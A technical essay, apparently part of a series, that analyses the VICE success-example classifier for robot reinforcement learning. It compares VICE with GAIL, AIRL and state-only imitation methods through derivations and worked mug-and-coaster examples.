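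There are too many possible camera images to sum over, so the second term has to be estimated from samples of the model. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) describes the same difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning. Early methods computed the normalising constant exactly, which is practical only in small, discrete problems with known dynamics. A later method, guided cost learning, trained a second distribution to produce the samples.

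VICE can use its policy as the second distribution, because the inference in part one trains the policy to match the posterior given the event. If that training works, running the policy produces the states and actions that the current model associates with success. When the network rates the parked gripper too highly, the policy visits that state, which provides the negative examples needed for the gradient.

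### Which queries need demonstrations

Under the ALL query, a whole trajectory follows the model from part one, with $\log p_\theta(e_t=1\mid s_t,a_t)$ as the reward at each step. This is the standard model of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Fitting it to demonstrations gives the same two-term gradient, summed over the steps of the trajectory.

ALL therefore counts every step of a demonstration as an occurrence of the event. If a person takes 35 steps to push the mug onto the coaster, all 35 are positive examples, including the first, when the mug is still far from the coaster. The event is closer to "the expert is acting well" than to "the mug is on the coaster", and learning it requires the full demonstration.

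AT and ANY need only one state-action pair from each demonstration. Under AT, it comes from step $t^*$, when the event happens, and under ANY, from whichever step the event happened at. Ten demonstrations of 35 steps yield 350 positive pairs under ALL but only ten under AT or ANY, and those ten don't show how the mug got there, so Fu and colleagues can replace demonstrations with outcomes. They still assume that whoever produced the data was acting optimally under the chosen query, so the photographs should show outcomes about as often as an ideal robot would reach them. Someone who moves a mug around a coaster by hand and photographs it has no particular reason to match those frequencies.

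Later work did not always match the query to the data. Singh and colleagues describe their policy as conditioned on the event happening at every step, which is the ALL query, but they train the classifier on images of outcomes. Taken literally as data for ALL, the images would mean that the mug is on the coaster from the first step onwards. No policy can reproduce that when every trial starts with the mug somewhere else.

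### A classifier that contains the policy

VICE trains a classifier to distinguish success examples from the policy's own states and actions. It structures the classifier so that this training approximates the likelihood gradient, which VICE does not compute directly.

For a fixed policy, the best discriminator outputs the examples' share of the combined density. The policy's density for a state–action pair is $\rho_\pi(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)$, how often it visits the state times how likely it is to choose the action there, so

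$$D^*(s,a)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(s,a)}{p_{\text{data}}(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)}$$

An ordinary discriminator learns this whole fraction. But Finn and colleagues noticed that when a program can calculate the generator's density, it can put the known value into the formula and leave the network to learn only the density of the data. They did this for entire trajectories. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed to single state–action pairs because whole trajectories gave very noisy estimates, and VICE takes its discriminator from there:

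$$D_\theta(s,a)=\frac{p_\theta(e=1\mid s,a)}{p_\theta(e=1\mid s,a)+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

The program can compute $\pi(a\mid s)$ exactly because the policy is its own network. It can't do the same for $\rho_\pi(s)$, which depends on the physics, and the formula omits that factor.

From here on, $p_\theta$ without arguments means $p_\theta(e=1\mid s,a)$. The discriminator's objective is the average of $\log D_\theta$ over the examples plus the average of $\log(1-D_\theta)$ over the policy's samples. Substituting the formula for $D_\theta$ and differentiating gives

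$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[2D_\theta\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta\big]$$

where $\mu$ is an equal mixture of examples and policy samples. The first term is exactly that of the likelihood gradient. The second has the form of importance sampling, which draws samples from a convenient distribution and reweights them to imitate another. The weight is $2D_\theta$. A pair with $p_\theta$ three times as large as $\pi(a\mid s)$ has $D_\theta=0.75$ and counts 1.5 times, while one with $p_\theta$ a third as large counts half.

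Whether the two gradients agree depends on whether these weights are correct. The proof by Fu, Luo and Levine assumes the policy is already optimal for the current reward. *f-IRL* (2020) shows that the necessary equalities hold only at the global optimum, where the policy has matched the expert and the discriminator is also optimal. It concludes that the earlier algorithm may optimise a biased objective. The criticism also applies to VICE, which has the same discriminator and improves the policy only a little between classifier updates. Until the end of training, the classifier's updates only approximate the likelihood gradient, and the proof does not bound the error.

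### The log-odds as a reward

The discriminator's log-odds have a simple form, because the two denominators cancel:

$$\log D_\theta-\log(1-D_\theta)=\log p_\theta(e=1\mid s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

The first part of the log-odds is the learned reward. The second part, averaged over the policy's actions, is the policy's entropy. Summing the log-odds over a trial and averaging over trials therefore gives the variational objective for ALL from part one, with a learned event probability instead of a hand-written one.

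If $p_\theta=0.2$ for some action, the log-odds are −0.92 when the policy takes that action half the time and +1.39 when it takes it one time in twenty. The learned reward, $\log p_\theta$, is −1.61 in both cases. The remaining term, $-\log\pi$, is a bonus that is larger for actions the policy seldom takes.

An implementation can pass the log-odds to an algorithm that maximises only reward, or pass $\log p_\theta$ to one that adds the entropy itself. Singh and colleagues do the latter. Passing the log-odds to an entropy-maximising algorithm would count the entropy twice.

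### Algorithm 1, step by step

The published algorithm begins with the user's examples, each a state and an action, and with an untrained policy and discriminator. (A photograph has no action attached, which Singh and colleagues later dealt with by sampling one from the policy.) It then repeats three steps:

1. Run the policy and record every state and action of each trial, from start to finish.
2. Train the discriminator by logistic regression, with the label 1 for the user's examples and 0 for the recorded pairs.
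3. Update the policy with respect to $p_\theta$, using the objective for the chosen query.

In the second step, the network computes $\log p_\theta$ for a pair $(s,a)$, and the program subtracts $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ and applies a sigmoid to the difference to get a number between 0 and 1. Apart from the subtraction, this is an ordinary binary classifier. In the third step, the program uses $p_\theta$ alone in the reward or recursion that part one gave for the chosen query.

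Suppose the policy has found the parked gripper and holds still there half the time, and $p_\theta$ for holding still is also 0.5. The discriminator then outputs 0.5 for that state-action pair. Because the pair is labeled 0, logistic regression pushes $\log p_\theta$ down. Once $p_\theta$ has fallen to 0.05, the discriminator outputs 0.09, and the reward for holding still has dropped from −0.69 to −3.0.

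Finn and colleagues expected a further benefit from using the known density. Their best $p_\theta$ is the density of the data, whatever the generator does, so the network has a fixed target, which might make training more stable. VICE gets only part of this benefit, because its target stays fixed when the policy changes its actions in a given state but moves when the policy changes which states it visits.

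### Matching trajectories and matching states

For the policy's samples to stand in for the model's, the policy's distribution over states and actions has to be close to $p_\theta(s,a\mid e=1)$. Policy training works on the divergence between whole trajectories. Write $E$ for whatever the query conditions on. For any step $t$, the trajectory divergence splits in two:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\tau)\,\|\,p_\theta(\tau\mid E)\big)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(s_t,a_t)\,\|\,p_\theta(s_t,a_t\mid E)\big)+\text{(divergence of the rest, given } s_t,a_t)$$

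The remainder can't be negative, so the trajectory divergence is an upper bound on the divergence that matters for learning. In their appendix, Fu and colleagues give this kind of argument for each of the three queries.

If the upper bound reaches zero, the policy's samples have exactly the right distribution. Otherwise, lowering the upper bound may only shrink the remainder. The bound can also be very loose. For example, suppose the model keeps the mug on one half of the coaster for both steps of a two-step trial, choosing left or right with equal probability. A policy that starts on either half with equal probability and always switches sides has the correct 50–50 split at each step, so the divergence of interest is zero. But the trajectory divergence is infinite, because the model never switches.

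When the dynamics are random, the bound cannot reach zero. The choice in part one between pushing the mug slowly and flicking it across the table is an example. In the exact posterior, a third of the trajectories are pushes and two-thirds are flicks, nearly all of which land on the coaster. The variational policy can't control whether a flick lands, so it almost always pushes, and the trajectory divergence stays at about 1.10 ($\log 3$) however long training goes on. The classifier's negatives are then almost all pushes, although the likelihood gradient requires twice as many flicks as pushes. In a nearly deterministic simulator, this error should be small.

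### The missing state distribution

The optimal discriminator has the policy's state distribution, $\rho_\pi(s)$, in its denominator, but the VICE discriminator doesn't. In their appendix, Fu and colleagues address this by replacing $\rho_\pi(s)$ with a uniform reference distribution, and they acknowledge that the negatives are then biased.

The argument does work if states are uniformly distributed. If every state was equally common before the successes were selected, a state's frequency among the success examples is proportional to its event probability. If the negatives also cover the states uniformly, dividing one density by the other only introduces a constant factor, so the network recovers $p(e=1\mid s,a)$ up to that constant. Singh and colleagues repeat the claim that the network recovers the event probability at convergence, but they omit the condition.

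But the real negatives come from the states the policy visits. A discriminator trained to its optimum on those gives

$$p_\theta(s,a)=\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)}\;\pi(a\mid s)$$

where $\rho_E(s,a)$ and $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ are the densities of state–action pairs among the examples and in the policy's trials. *f-IRL* derives this relation for the earlier algorithm and points out that such a quantity can't be a fixed reward, because it depends on the current policy.

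The effect is large. Ignoring actions, suppose half the examples show the mug on the left half of the coaster. When the policy spends 5 per cent of its time in such states, the ratio is 10. When it spends half its time there, the ratio is 1, and at 90 per cent it is 0.56. The ratio changes even though the mug is on the coaster in all of these states. If the policy matches the examples exactly, the ratio is 1 everywhere and $p_\theta$ equals $\pi(a\mid s)$, so $p_\theta$ gives the probability of an action in that state and no information about whether the state is a success.

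The bias acknowledged in the appendix is also useful, because negatives sampled uniformly would almost never include a parked gripper. But with this bias, $p_\theta$ is no longer literally an event probability.

Correct negatives would not solve the whole problem either. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, prove that success examples cannot determine the event probability, even together with unlimited data about how the world behaves. Let $p_U(s)$ be how often the user visited each state while collecting examples. Then

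$$p(e=1\mid s)=\frac{p_U(s\mid e=1)}{p_U(s)}\;p_U(e=1)$$

The examples provide only the numerator of the success probability, because they record successes but not attempts. Suppose a user tries one way of placing the mug 90 times and another way 10 times, and each succeeds five times. The first works about 6 per cent of the time and the second 50 per cent, but these rates can't be calculated from the ten photographs of successes.

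Any method therefore has to assume something about $p_U(s)$. According to Eysenbach and colleagues, VICE and several other methods implicitly assume that the user visited states as often as they occur in the agent's own data. In their example, a person photographs a tidied room with most objects on a shelf at eye level, while the robot mostly deals with the shelf near the floor. The robot would infer that high shelves are more satisfactory, although they may be much harder for it to reach. The basic form of their own method makes the same assumption, and they report that it often succeeds even when the assumption is false. They also derive a version that optimises for the worst possible $p_U(s)$.

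### First events and ordinary time steps

The ANY query has a further mismatch. Its data come from the step at which the event first happens, so the model's samples should as well. If $c_t$ is the event probability at step $t$, the chance that the first event falls on that step is

$$c_t\prod_{k<t}(1-c_k)$$

Path B in part one had event probabilities of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.95. If the event happens, its first occurrence is at the third step 98 per cent of the time. A faithful version of the algorithm would therefore take nearly all its negatives for such a trial from the third step. Algorithm 1 takes a third from each step, because it collects every state of the trial. AT has the same problem, since its negatives ought to come from $t^*$ alone.

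This changes what the two networks can converge to. The examples all show the mug on the coaster, but every trial includes the steps it takes to get there, so the policy's states can never match the examples. If a policy reaches the coaster at step 35 of 50 and stays there, 16 of its 50 states are successes, or 32 per cent. If success images all look alike and an ordinary classifier sees equal numbers of positives and negatives, its best output for a success is $1/(1+0.32)$, or 0.76. For a policy that arrives at step 10, it is 0.55. Both values would be 0.5 if the negatives came from the first event only.

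The mismatch is partly helpful, because a classifier that still outputs 0.76 for a success can still tell it from an approach. But the score of a finished task now depends on how long the robot took to finish it, and falls as the robot improves, which the ANY derivation does not call for.

### The reviewers' objection and the answer

A NeurIPS reviewer of Fu and colleagues' submission saw a "big gap between theory and practice". The theorems use $\log p(e=1\mid s,a)$ as the reward. The reviewer reasoned that a classifier trained by logistic regression estimates that probability as $D$, so the reward should be $\log D$. The submitted algorithm instead used $\log D-\log(1-D)$. The reviewer also could not tell whether the discriminator contained the policy.

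The final paper resolves both points by defining the discriminator with $\pi(a\mid s)$ in its denominator. $D$ is then the probability that a pair came from the examples rather than the policy, and the $p_\theta$ inside it is the event probability. The log-odds are the theorem's reward plus the entropy term already in the variational objective. Fu and colleagues also dropped the log-odds line from the published algorithm, which updates the policy with respect to $p_\theta$.

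The reviewer raised the score after reading the authors' reply. A second reviewer, who had found the paper very hard to follow without its supplementary material, also raised the score after the authors promised a clearer version. The third found the results convincing but did not claim expertise in all the methods. No reviewer discussed the state distribution or the first-event problem.

The answer is algebraically sound for the ALL query, provided the implementation puts the policy into the discriminator. With an ordinary classifier, the reviewer's objection stands. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) shows that the log-odds of the best unrestricted discriminator are then $\log\rho_E(s,a)-\log\rho_\pi(s,a)$, which compares two frequencies and contains no event probability.

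Scale is also a problem for ANY. Its recursion requires true probabilities, but the derivation fixes $p_\theta$ only up to a constant. With continuous actions, the matching condition $p_\theta=\pi(a\mid s)$ can even require a value above 1, since $\pi$ is then a density. The gripper parked for 50 steps, which scored 0.995 in part one, would score only 0.39 if its $p_\theta$ were a tenth as high. Under ALL, multiplying every $p_\theta$ by ten adds 2.3 to the reward at every step, which leaves the best policy unchanged over a fixed number of steps. ANY therefore has the weakest connection to the learned classifier, even though it is the query that best describes goal-reaching tasks.

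The last discrepancy is the weight on entropy, which is exactly 1 in the log-odds, whereas Fu and colleagues trained with 0.1 and 0.01. Suppose the policy makes a single choice, and 60 per cent of the examples show the mug on the left half of the coaster and 40 per cent on the right. With a weight of 1, the best policy copies that split. With 0.1, it goes left 98 per cent of the time, and the classifier does not correct this because its formula includes $\pi$ and so already accounts for the policy's preference. The policy's distribution no longer matches the examples, but this does not matter to a user who only wants the mug on the coaster.

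## How VICE relates to GAIL, AIRL and state-only imitation

VICE takes most of its training procedure from adversarial imitation learning, in which a classifier compares a policy's behaviour with an expert's and its output becomes the policy's reward. The most similar methods, GAIL and AIRL, learn from full demonstrations. Comparing VICE with them gives a way to describe its objective without event variables. Under certain conditions, training moves the policy's state distribution towards that of the success examples. Even then, the policy can't match that distribution, because a robot can't spend a whole trial in states where the task is already complete.

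### GAIL and AIRL

Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon published generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) in 2016. GAIL trains a discriminator $D(s,a)$ to distinguish state–action pairs in an expert's demonstrations from those the current policy produces. The discriminator has no special structure, and the policy trains on a reward computed from its output.

Ho and Ermon derived this method from inverse reinforcement learning. They looked for a cost function (a reward with its sign reversed) under which the expert does better than any other policy, with a penalty on the cost function. As *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* recounts, they proved that learning such a cost and then training a policy on it has the same result as directly minimising a measure of the gap between $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ and $\rho_E(s,a)$, with an entropy bonus. The penalty determines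 the measure, and GAIL's penalty gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

If GAIL succeeds completely, its discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state and action. Fu, Luo and Levine point out that the discriminator is then unsuitable as a reward, since a second robot can't learn anything from a constant. The policy is therefore GAIL's only useful output.

VICE takes its discriminator from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), replacing AIRL's $\exp f(s,a)$ with $p_\theta(e=1\mid s,a)$. AIRL trains the policy on the discriminator's log-odds, $f(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$. When training succeeds, $f$ equals the log-probability that the best policy gives to each action, which is also the action's advantage, the amount by which its value exceeds the value of the state. So $f$ still ranks actions even when the discriminator gives the same output for every input. A further version of AIRL splits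 $f$ into a state-only reward and a shaping term, so that the reward still works if the dynamics change. In the AIRL paper's tests, AIRL imitated experts about as well as GAIL, and it did far better when the environment changed after the reward had been learned.

Eysenbach and colleagues call VICE the same algorithm as AIRL, applied to success examples instead of demonstrations. This is fair for the ALL query, but AIRL has no equivalent of the ANY recursion. Switching to success examples can also matter as much as changing the algorithm, because it removes the actions from the data and changes what the policy can match.

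### Removing the actions

AIRL compares state–action pairs. The chain rule splits its divergence into a part about states and a part about actions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho_\pi(s,a)\,\|\,\rho_E(s,a)\big)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho_\pi(s)\,\|\,\rho_E(s)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\pi}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_E(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

A photograph of a mug on a coaster gives no information about the expert's policy $\pi_E$, yet the 2018 form of VICE requires an action with every example. Making $f$ depend on the state alone doesn't remove this requirement, because computing $\pi(a\mid s)$ in the discriminator's denominator still takes an action. Singh and colleagues therefore draw an action for each photograph from the current policy.

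The positive pairs then have density $\rho_E(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)$, and the negative pairs have density $\rho_\pi(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)$. The best possible discriminator has log-odds of

$$\log\frac{\rho_E(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\rho_\pi(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)}=\log\frac{\rho_E(s)}{\rho_\pi(s)}$$

The policy cancels, so the action carries no information about which set a pair came from. In the chain rule, the policy replaces the expert, so the second term is zero and only the comparison of states remains.

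Singh and colleagues, however, combine a network $f(s)$ that depends only on the image with AIRL's formula, whose log-odds are $f(s)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$. For these log-odds to equal $\log\rho_E(s)/\rho_\pi(s)$, $f(s)$ would have to change with the probability of the action, which a function of the state can't do. The formula can give the right answer only if the policy is equally likely to choose every action.

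Otherwise logistic regression finds a compromise. Setting the derivative of its objective to zero at each state shows that it chooses $f(s)$ so that the discriminator's output is right on average over the policy's actions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[D(s,a)\big]=\frac{\rho_E(s)}{\rho_E(s)+\rho_\pi(s)}$$

Suppose a state is equally common among the examples and in the policy's trials, so the discriminator should output 0.5. If the policy takes one action there 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, the best $f(s)$ is −0.28, and the discriminator outputs 0.46 for the common action and 0.88 for the rare one. In another state, also equally common in both sets, where the policy takes each action half the time, the best $f(s)$ is −0.69.

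Singh and colleagues use $f(s)$ as the reward, so the second state gets a lower reward than the first, although neither looks more like success. Roughly, $f(s)$ is the correct log-odds minus the policy's entropy in that state. Their reinforcement learning algorithm adds an entropy bonus, which nearly cancels the subtracted entropy when its weight is 1. The totals are then 0.05 and 0, where the correct value is 0 for both. A smaller weight leaves a penalty on states where the policy's actions vary.

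The argument for sampling the actions is that it does not change the fixed point of training, because the policy approaches the expert's policy at convergence and so supplies the same actions the expert would have. This reasoning works for demonstrations but not for a set of photographs, because there is no expert policy to approach.

A simpler option is to leave $\pi$ out and train an ordinary classifier $D(s)$ on states, without sampling actions. The optimal classifier's log-odds are exactly $\log\rho_E(s)/\rho_\pi(s)$. Eysenbach and colleagues did this for the versions of VICE and similar methods in their comparisons. However, this loses the link to the event model, because $D(s)$ doesn't contain an event probability.

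| Method | Positive examples | Discriminator's log-odds | What the classifier compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | Expert's states and actions | Unrestricted, from $s$ and $a$ | States and actions |
| AIRL | Expert's states and actions | $f(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ | States and actions |
| VICE, 2018 form | Success states with actions | $\log p_\theta(e=1\mid s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ | States and actions |
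| VICE, 2019 form | Success images, sampled actions | $f(s)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ | States, approximately |
| Plain state classifier | Success images | Unrestricted, from $s$ | States |

Dropping the action term may hurt performance only slightly. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* compared AIRL with behavioral cloning, which learns to copy the expert's actions by supervised learning without trying to match the states that follow. With four demonstrations of the running HalfCheetah, each thinned to every twentieth step, cloning had an average return of −62 and AIRL 8,043. On a four-legged robot, the figures were 82 and 6,024. The paper concludes that most of AIRL's advantage comes from matching states. Every method in this comparison used actions, so the result supports the state-only form only indirectly.

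### What the log-odds reward minimises

The clearest case is a plain state classifier that trains on equal numbers of example states and states from the current policy, whose trials all last $T$ steps. The best classifier's log-odds are $\log\rho_E(s)/\rho_\pi(s)$. For any reward $h(s)$, the expected total over a trial is $T$ times its average over the states that the policy visits:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}h(s_t)\Big]=T\sum_s\rho_\pi(s)\,h(s)$$

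Putting the log-odds in place of $h$ gives

$$T\sum_s\rho_\pi(s)\log\frac{\rho_E(s)}{\rho_\pi(s)}=-T\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho_\pi\,\|\,\rho_E\big)$$

The expected return is therefore the KL divergence with its sign reversed, times the length of the trial.

This does not yet prove that training lowers the divergence, because the classifier stays still while the policy changes. Let the policy move to a new state distribution $\rho'$ while the reward still comes from the old one. The return per step is now

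$$\sum_s\rho'(s)\log\frac{\rho_E(s)}{\rho_\pi(s)}=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho'\,\|\,\rho_E\big)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho'\,\|\,\rho_\pi\big)$$

The last term measures how far the policy has moved. For small moves, this term grows with the square of the distance, while the first term changes in proportion to the distance. The frozen reward therefore has the same gradient as the negative divergence, and small steps along this gradient bring the policy closer to the examples.

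Large steps may not lower the divergence. The earlier policy leaves the mug on the left half of the coaster nine times in ten, while the examples are split evenly. The log-odds are −0.59 on the left and 1.61 on the right. A shift to 80 per cent left lowers the divergence from 0.37 to 0.19. But a policy that always leaves the mug on the right gets the highest frozen reward, and its divergence is 0.69, higher than the initial 0.37.

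The published version of this argument is more general and applies to f-divergences, which are measures of the form $\sum_s\rho_\pi(s)\,f\big(\rho_E(s)/\rho_\pi(s)\big)$, where $f$ is convex and $f(1)=0$. The paper's algorithm, f-MAX, trains a network to estimate the chosen divergence and converts the estimate into a reward. With $f(u)=-\log u$, the divergence is the KL divergence above and the reward is the log-odds minus 1, which is equivalent to the log-odds when all trials are equally long. The paper derives this for state–action pairs, identifies the result with AIRL, and notes that the argument also works for states alone.

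For GAIL, the proof starts from Goodfellow and colleagues' earlier result, with the policy as the generator:

$$\max_D\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[\log D]+\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[\log(1-D)]\Big\}=2\,\mathrm{JSD}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,\rho_E)-\log 4$$

The policy directly affects only the second average. It also affects which discriminator is best, but because the best discriminator maximizes the value, a small change in $D$ leaves the value the same to first order. The policy's gradient is therefore the same as if $D$ were fixed. Reducing the Jensen–Shannon divergence then means lowering the average of $\log(1-D)$, so the policy's reward is $-\log(1-D)$.

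Accounts of GAIL differ on its reward and the divergence it minimises. The f-MAX paper gives the reward as $\log D$ and the divergence as Jensen–Shannon. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), a survey of imitation without action labels, gives the log-odds as the reward and the KL divergence as the objective. The survey's pairing is consistent, but it describes AIRL's objective. The f-MAX pairing is inconsistent because $\log D$ is the log-odds plus $\log(1-D)$, so following it lowers the KL divergence minus *twice* the Jensen–Shannon divergence. An implementation's reward formula is therefore a better guide to what it minimises than its name.

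The three rewards behave differently, as their values for an ideal classifier show:

| Frequency among examples ÷ frequency in trials | $\log D-\log(1-D)$ | $-\log(1-D)$ | $\log D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 | 1.61 | −0.22 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| 1/4 | −1.39 | 0.22 | −1.61 |
| 0 | −∞ | 0 | −∞ |

All three favor states that the policy visits too rarely. But $-\log(1-D)$ is never negative and $\log D$ is never positive, which matters if trials can end early. With $\log D$, a robot that loses reward at every step gains by ending the trial early, even if that means knocking the mug off the table. With $-\log(1-D)$, it can earn reward at every step and so gain by prolonging the trial. The proof avoids this problem only by assuming that all trials have the same length.

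### Conditions for the equivalence

The KL divergence describes the objective exactly only if the classifier is optimal for the current policy. In practice, the classifier gets a limited number of updates before the policy changes. Implementations may also limit its output, as in the f-MAX experiments, which kept the log-odds between -10 and 10. The KL divergence then only approximates the objective, and it is least accurate for states that almost never appear in the examples.

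The negatives must come from the current policy. Singh and colleagues take them from the replay buffer, which also holds the trials of earlier policies, and don't reweight them. They cite earlier work that found the weights unnecessary in theory and in practice. Let $\rho_R$ be the distribution of states in the buffer. With an optimal classifier, the return per step becomes

$$\sum_s\rho_\pi(s)\log\frac{\rho_E(s)}{\rho_R(s)}=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,\rho_E)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,\rho_R)$$

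The extra term rewards the policy for differing from its own past. If the policy now spends 60 per cent of its time with the mug on the coaster but such states make up only 5 per cent of the buffer, the log-odds for success are 3.0 instead of 0.51. This could be an advantage, since the reward for a newly discovered success lasts longer, but the objective differs from the one in the proof.

The classifier and the policy must also weight time steps in the same way. A policy that maximises discounted return gives early steps more weight, but a classifier usually draws its negatives evenly from all steps. If the last six steps of a ten-step trial are successes, they make up 60 per cent of the steps but only 47 per cent of the total weight under a discount factor of 0.9. Fu and colleagues used a factor of 0.99 for VICE, which gives the last step of a 100-step trial 37 per cent of the weight of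 the first. Discounting the negatives by the same factor would make the classifier's weighting match the policy's.

### A target that no policy can reach

The expert's policy can match demonstrations exactly, but no policy can do the same for success examples, because every trial also includes the steps before success (see part two).

In a hypothetical ten-step trial, the robot spends the first four steps pushing the mug and the other six with the mug on the coaster. For simplicity, we treat "mug on the coaster" as a single state. It makes up 100 per cent of the examples and 60 per cent of the policy's visits, so the best classifier outputs $1/(1+0.6)=0.625$ for it, and the log-odds are $\log(1/0.6)=0.51$. The states along the way never occur among the examples, so they have $D=0$ and log-odds of minus infinity.

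The KL divergence is then infinite, as it also is for a policy that reaches the coaster in two steps and for one that never touches the mug. Every policy that starts away from the goal has the same score, so the claim that VICE minimises the KL divergence to the success examples can't be literally true for an ideal classifier. Eysenbach and colleagues make a related point about a result of their own. If some policy matches the examples exactly, further rounds of their training can leave it unchanged. They write that most practical environments have no such policy, because it would have to spend every time step in success states.

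The Jensen–Shannon divergence doesn't have this problem. It is 0.69 for a policy that never succeeds, 0.16 for the policy that takes four steps and 0.07 for one that takes two. For the four-step policy, GAIL's reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is 0 on the way to the goal and 0.98 at the goal. In theory, then, GAIL's reward suits success examples better than the log-odds.

In practice, the log-odds stay finite because the network is smooth and imperfect or because the program limits its output. With a limit of −10, the four-step policy has a return of 4 × (−10) + 6 × 0.51, or about −37, and the two-step policy has a return of about −18. The faster policy gets the higher return, as a user would want, but nearly all of the difference comes from the −10 at each step before success and very little from the comparison with the examples.

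Taking negatives only from the step when the event first happens, as the ANY derivation requires, would avoid the problem, because a policy can match the examples at that step.

Another solution is to include states leading up to the goal in the target. The f-MAX paper tried this with a simulated arm that pushes a cylinder to a goal. A short script generated 200 imaginary trials, in which half of the points lay along a straight line from the arm to the cylinder and the other half had both the arm and the cylinder near the goal. The policy learned to push the cylinder from these points, without demonstrations or a reward function, though the paper reports that it fell far short of what the task's usual reward achieves. The target did not have to be exactly reachable, but someone had to describe the arm's approach in terms of object positions, which a user who provides success examples does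 not have to do.

### What success examples leave undetermined

Even with a perfect classifier and a reachable target, the log-odds would not measure how likely a state is to count as success. As part two explained, the examples leave out how often the user visited each state, $p_U(s)$. Eysenbach and colleagues apply this objection directly to VICE's classifier. In logarithms, their result is

$$\log\frac{\rho_E(s)}{\rho_\pi(s)}=\log p(e=1\mid s)+\log\frac{p_U(s)}{\rho_\pi(s)}+\text{const.}$$

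The first term on the right is the event model's reward. The second is a bonus for states that the user visited more often than the policy does, whether or not they are better. This bonus is the same for all states only if the user and the policy visit states in the same proportions. In the earlier mug example, one way of placing the mug succeeded 6 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, but the user ended up with five photographs of each. If the policy uses both ways equally often, the classifier scores them equally, and a policy that matches the examples will use the worse way half the time.

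This objection matters less when a single image shows whether the mug is on the coaster. Then $p(e=1\mid s)$ is 1 or 0, and the user's habits can affect only which of several acceptable outcomes the robot prefers. The objection matters more when the state leaves success uncertain, or when the user's favorite outcome is hard for the robot. For example, a robot that gets more reward for using the high shelf may keep dropping things on the way up when it could have used the low one.

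One response is to assume the worst about $p_U(s)$. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the policy with the best guaranteed success rate is the one that minimises the squared Hellinger distance to the examples,

$$H^2=\sum_s\Big(\sqrt{\rho_E(s)}-\sqrt{\rho_\pi(s)}\Big)^2$$

where $\rho_\pi$ gives later states less weight, as discounting does. This too is an f-divergence, and it never exceeds 2. Leaving the discounting aside, it is 0.45 for the policy that takes four of the ten steps to reach the coaster and 0.21 for the one that takes two. So there is a reason to imitate the distribution of the examples that doesn't depend on the event model or on a reachable target: a policy that covers all the outcomes in the photographs will still do reasonably well if some of them turn out to be poor ones. It is an argument for this particular distance, though, and VICE minimises another.

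They also ran a small test on a flat surface with two groups of success states, one nearer to the agent. Their method, which learns to predict future success directly, went straight to the nearer group when its comparison data came evenly from the whole surface. When the data came from the current policy and they refreshed it periodically, the final policy visited both groups. Frequent visits to one group add its states to the comparison data, which lowers the classifier's output there and makes the other group more attractive. VICE has the same feedback. Whether it helps depends on what the user wants. Someone who photographed a book in each of two empty slots probably doesn't mind if the robot always picks the nearer one.

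A more basic limit is that the classifier must give the same score to any two states that produce the same image. A camera directly above the table may not show whether the mug is standing on the coaster or hanging from the gripper just over it, and a single frame can't show whether the mug is at rest or sliding across. The divergence between the image distributions can never be larger than the divergence between the underlying state distributions, but it can be much smaller, so a policy may match the photographs perfectly and never complete the task.

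Fresh negatives don't help when a failure looks exactly like a success, because any negative that lowers the score of one also lowers the score of the other. They work for the parked gripper because a gripper looks different from a mug.

Singh and colleagues give an example in which the observation left out the part of the state that defined the task. A robot had to drape a cloth over a box. One policy observed only the gripper's position and received a hand-written reward for bringing the gripper close to a target position. It moved there in a straight line and left the cloth undraped. Policies trained on camera images with learned rewards did drape it. The solution was a better observation, which no improvement to the classifier could have replaced.

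### VICE among methods that learn from observation

Researchers now usually call imitation without actions "learning from observation" or "state-only imitation". Burnwal and colleagues divide its methods into four groups. Supervised methods fit a policy directly, often after guessing the missing actions. A second group chooses a goal state from the demonstration and uses a second policy to reach it. A third group, which the fixed classifier also fits, computes a fixed reward from the demonstrations and then runs ordinary reinforcement learning. The last group, distribution matching, reduces the divergence between the expert's and the learner's state distributions.

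VICE is one of the adversarial methods in this last group. The survey calls the alternative to adversarial training DICE (distribution correction estimation). DICE methods first estimate the state distribution that the learner should have, then extract a policy from it. Several of them use only stored data and replace the adversarial training of two networks with a single minimisation.

The survey's main reason for dropping actions is that they are often hard to obtain. Another reason it gives, which also applies to VICE, is that the learner may be unable to perform the expert's actions when their bodies differ. A slow robot can't copy a fast one movement for movement, but it may be able to pass through the same states. The person who places a mug by hand and photographs it is an extreme case, because their body differs from the robot's and their movements aren't recorded.

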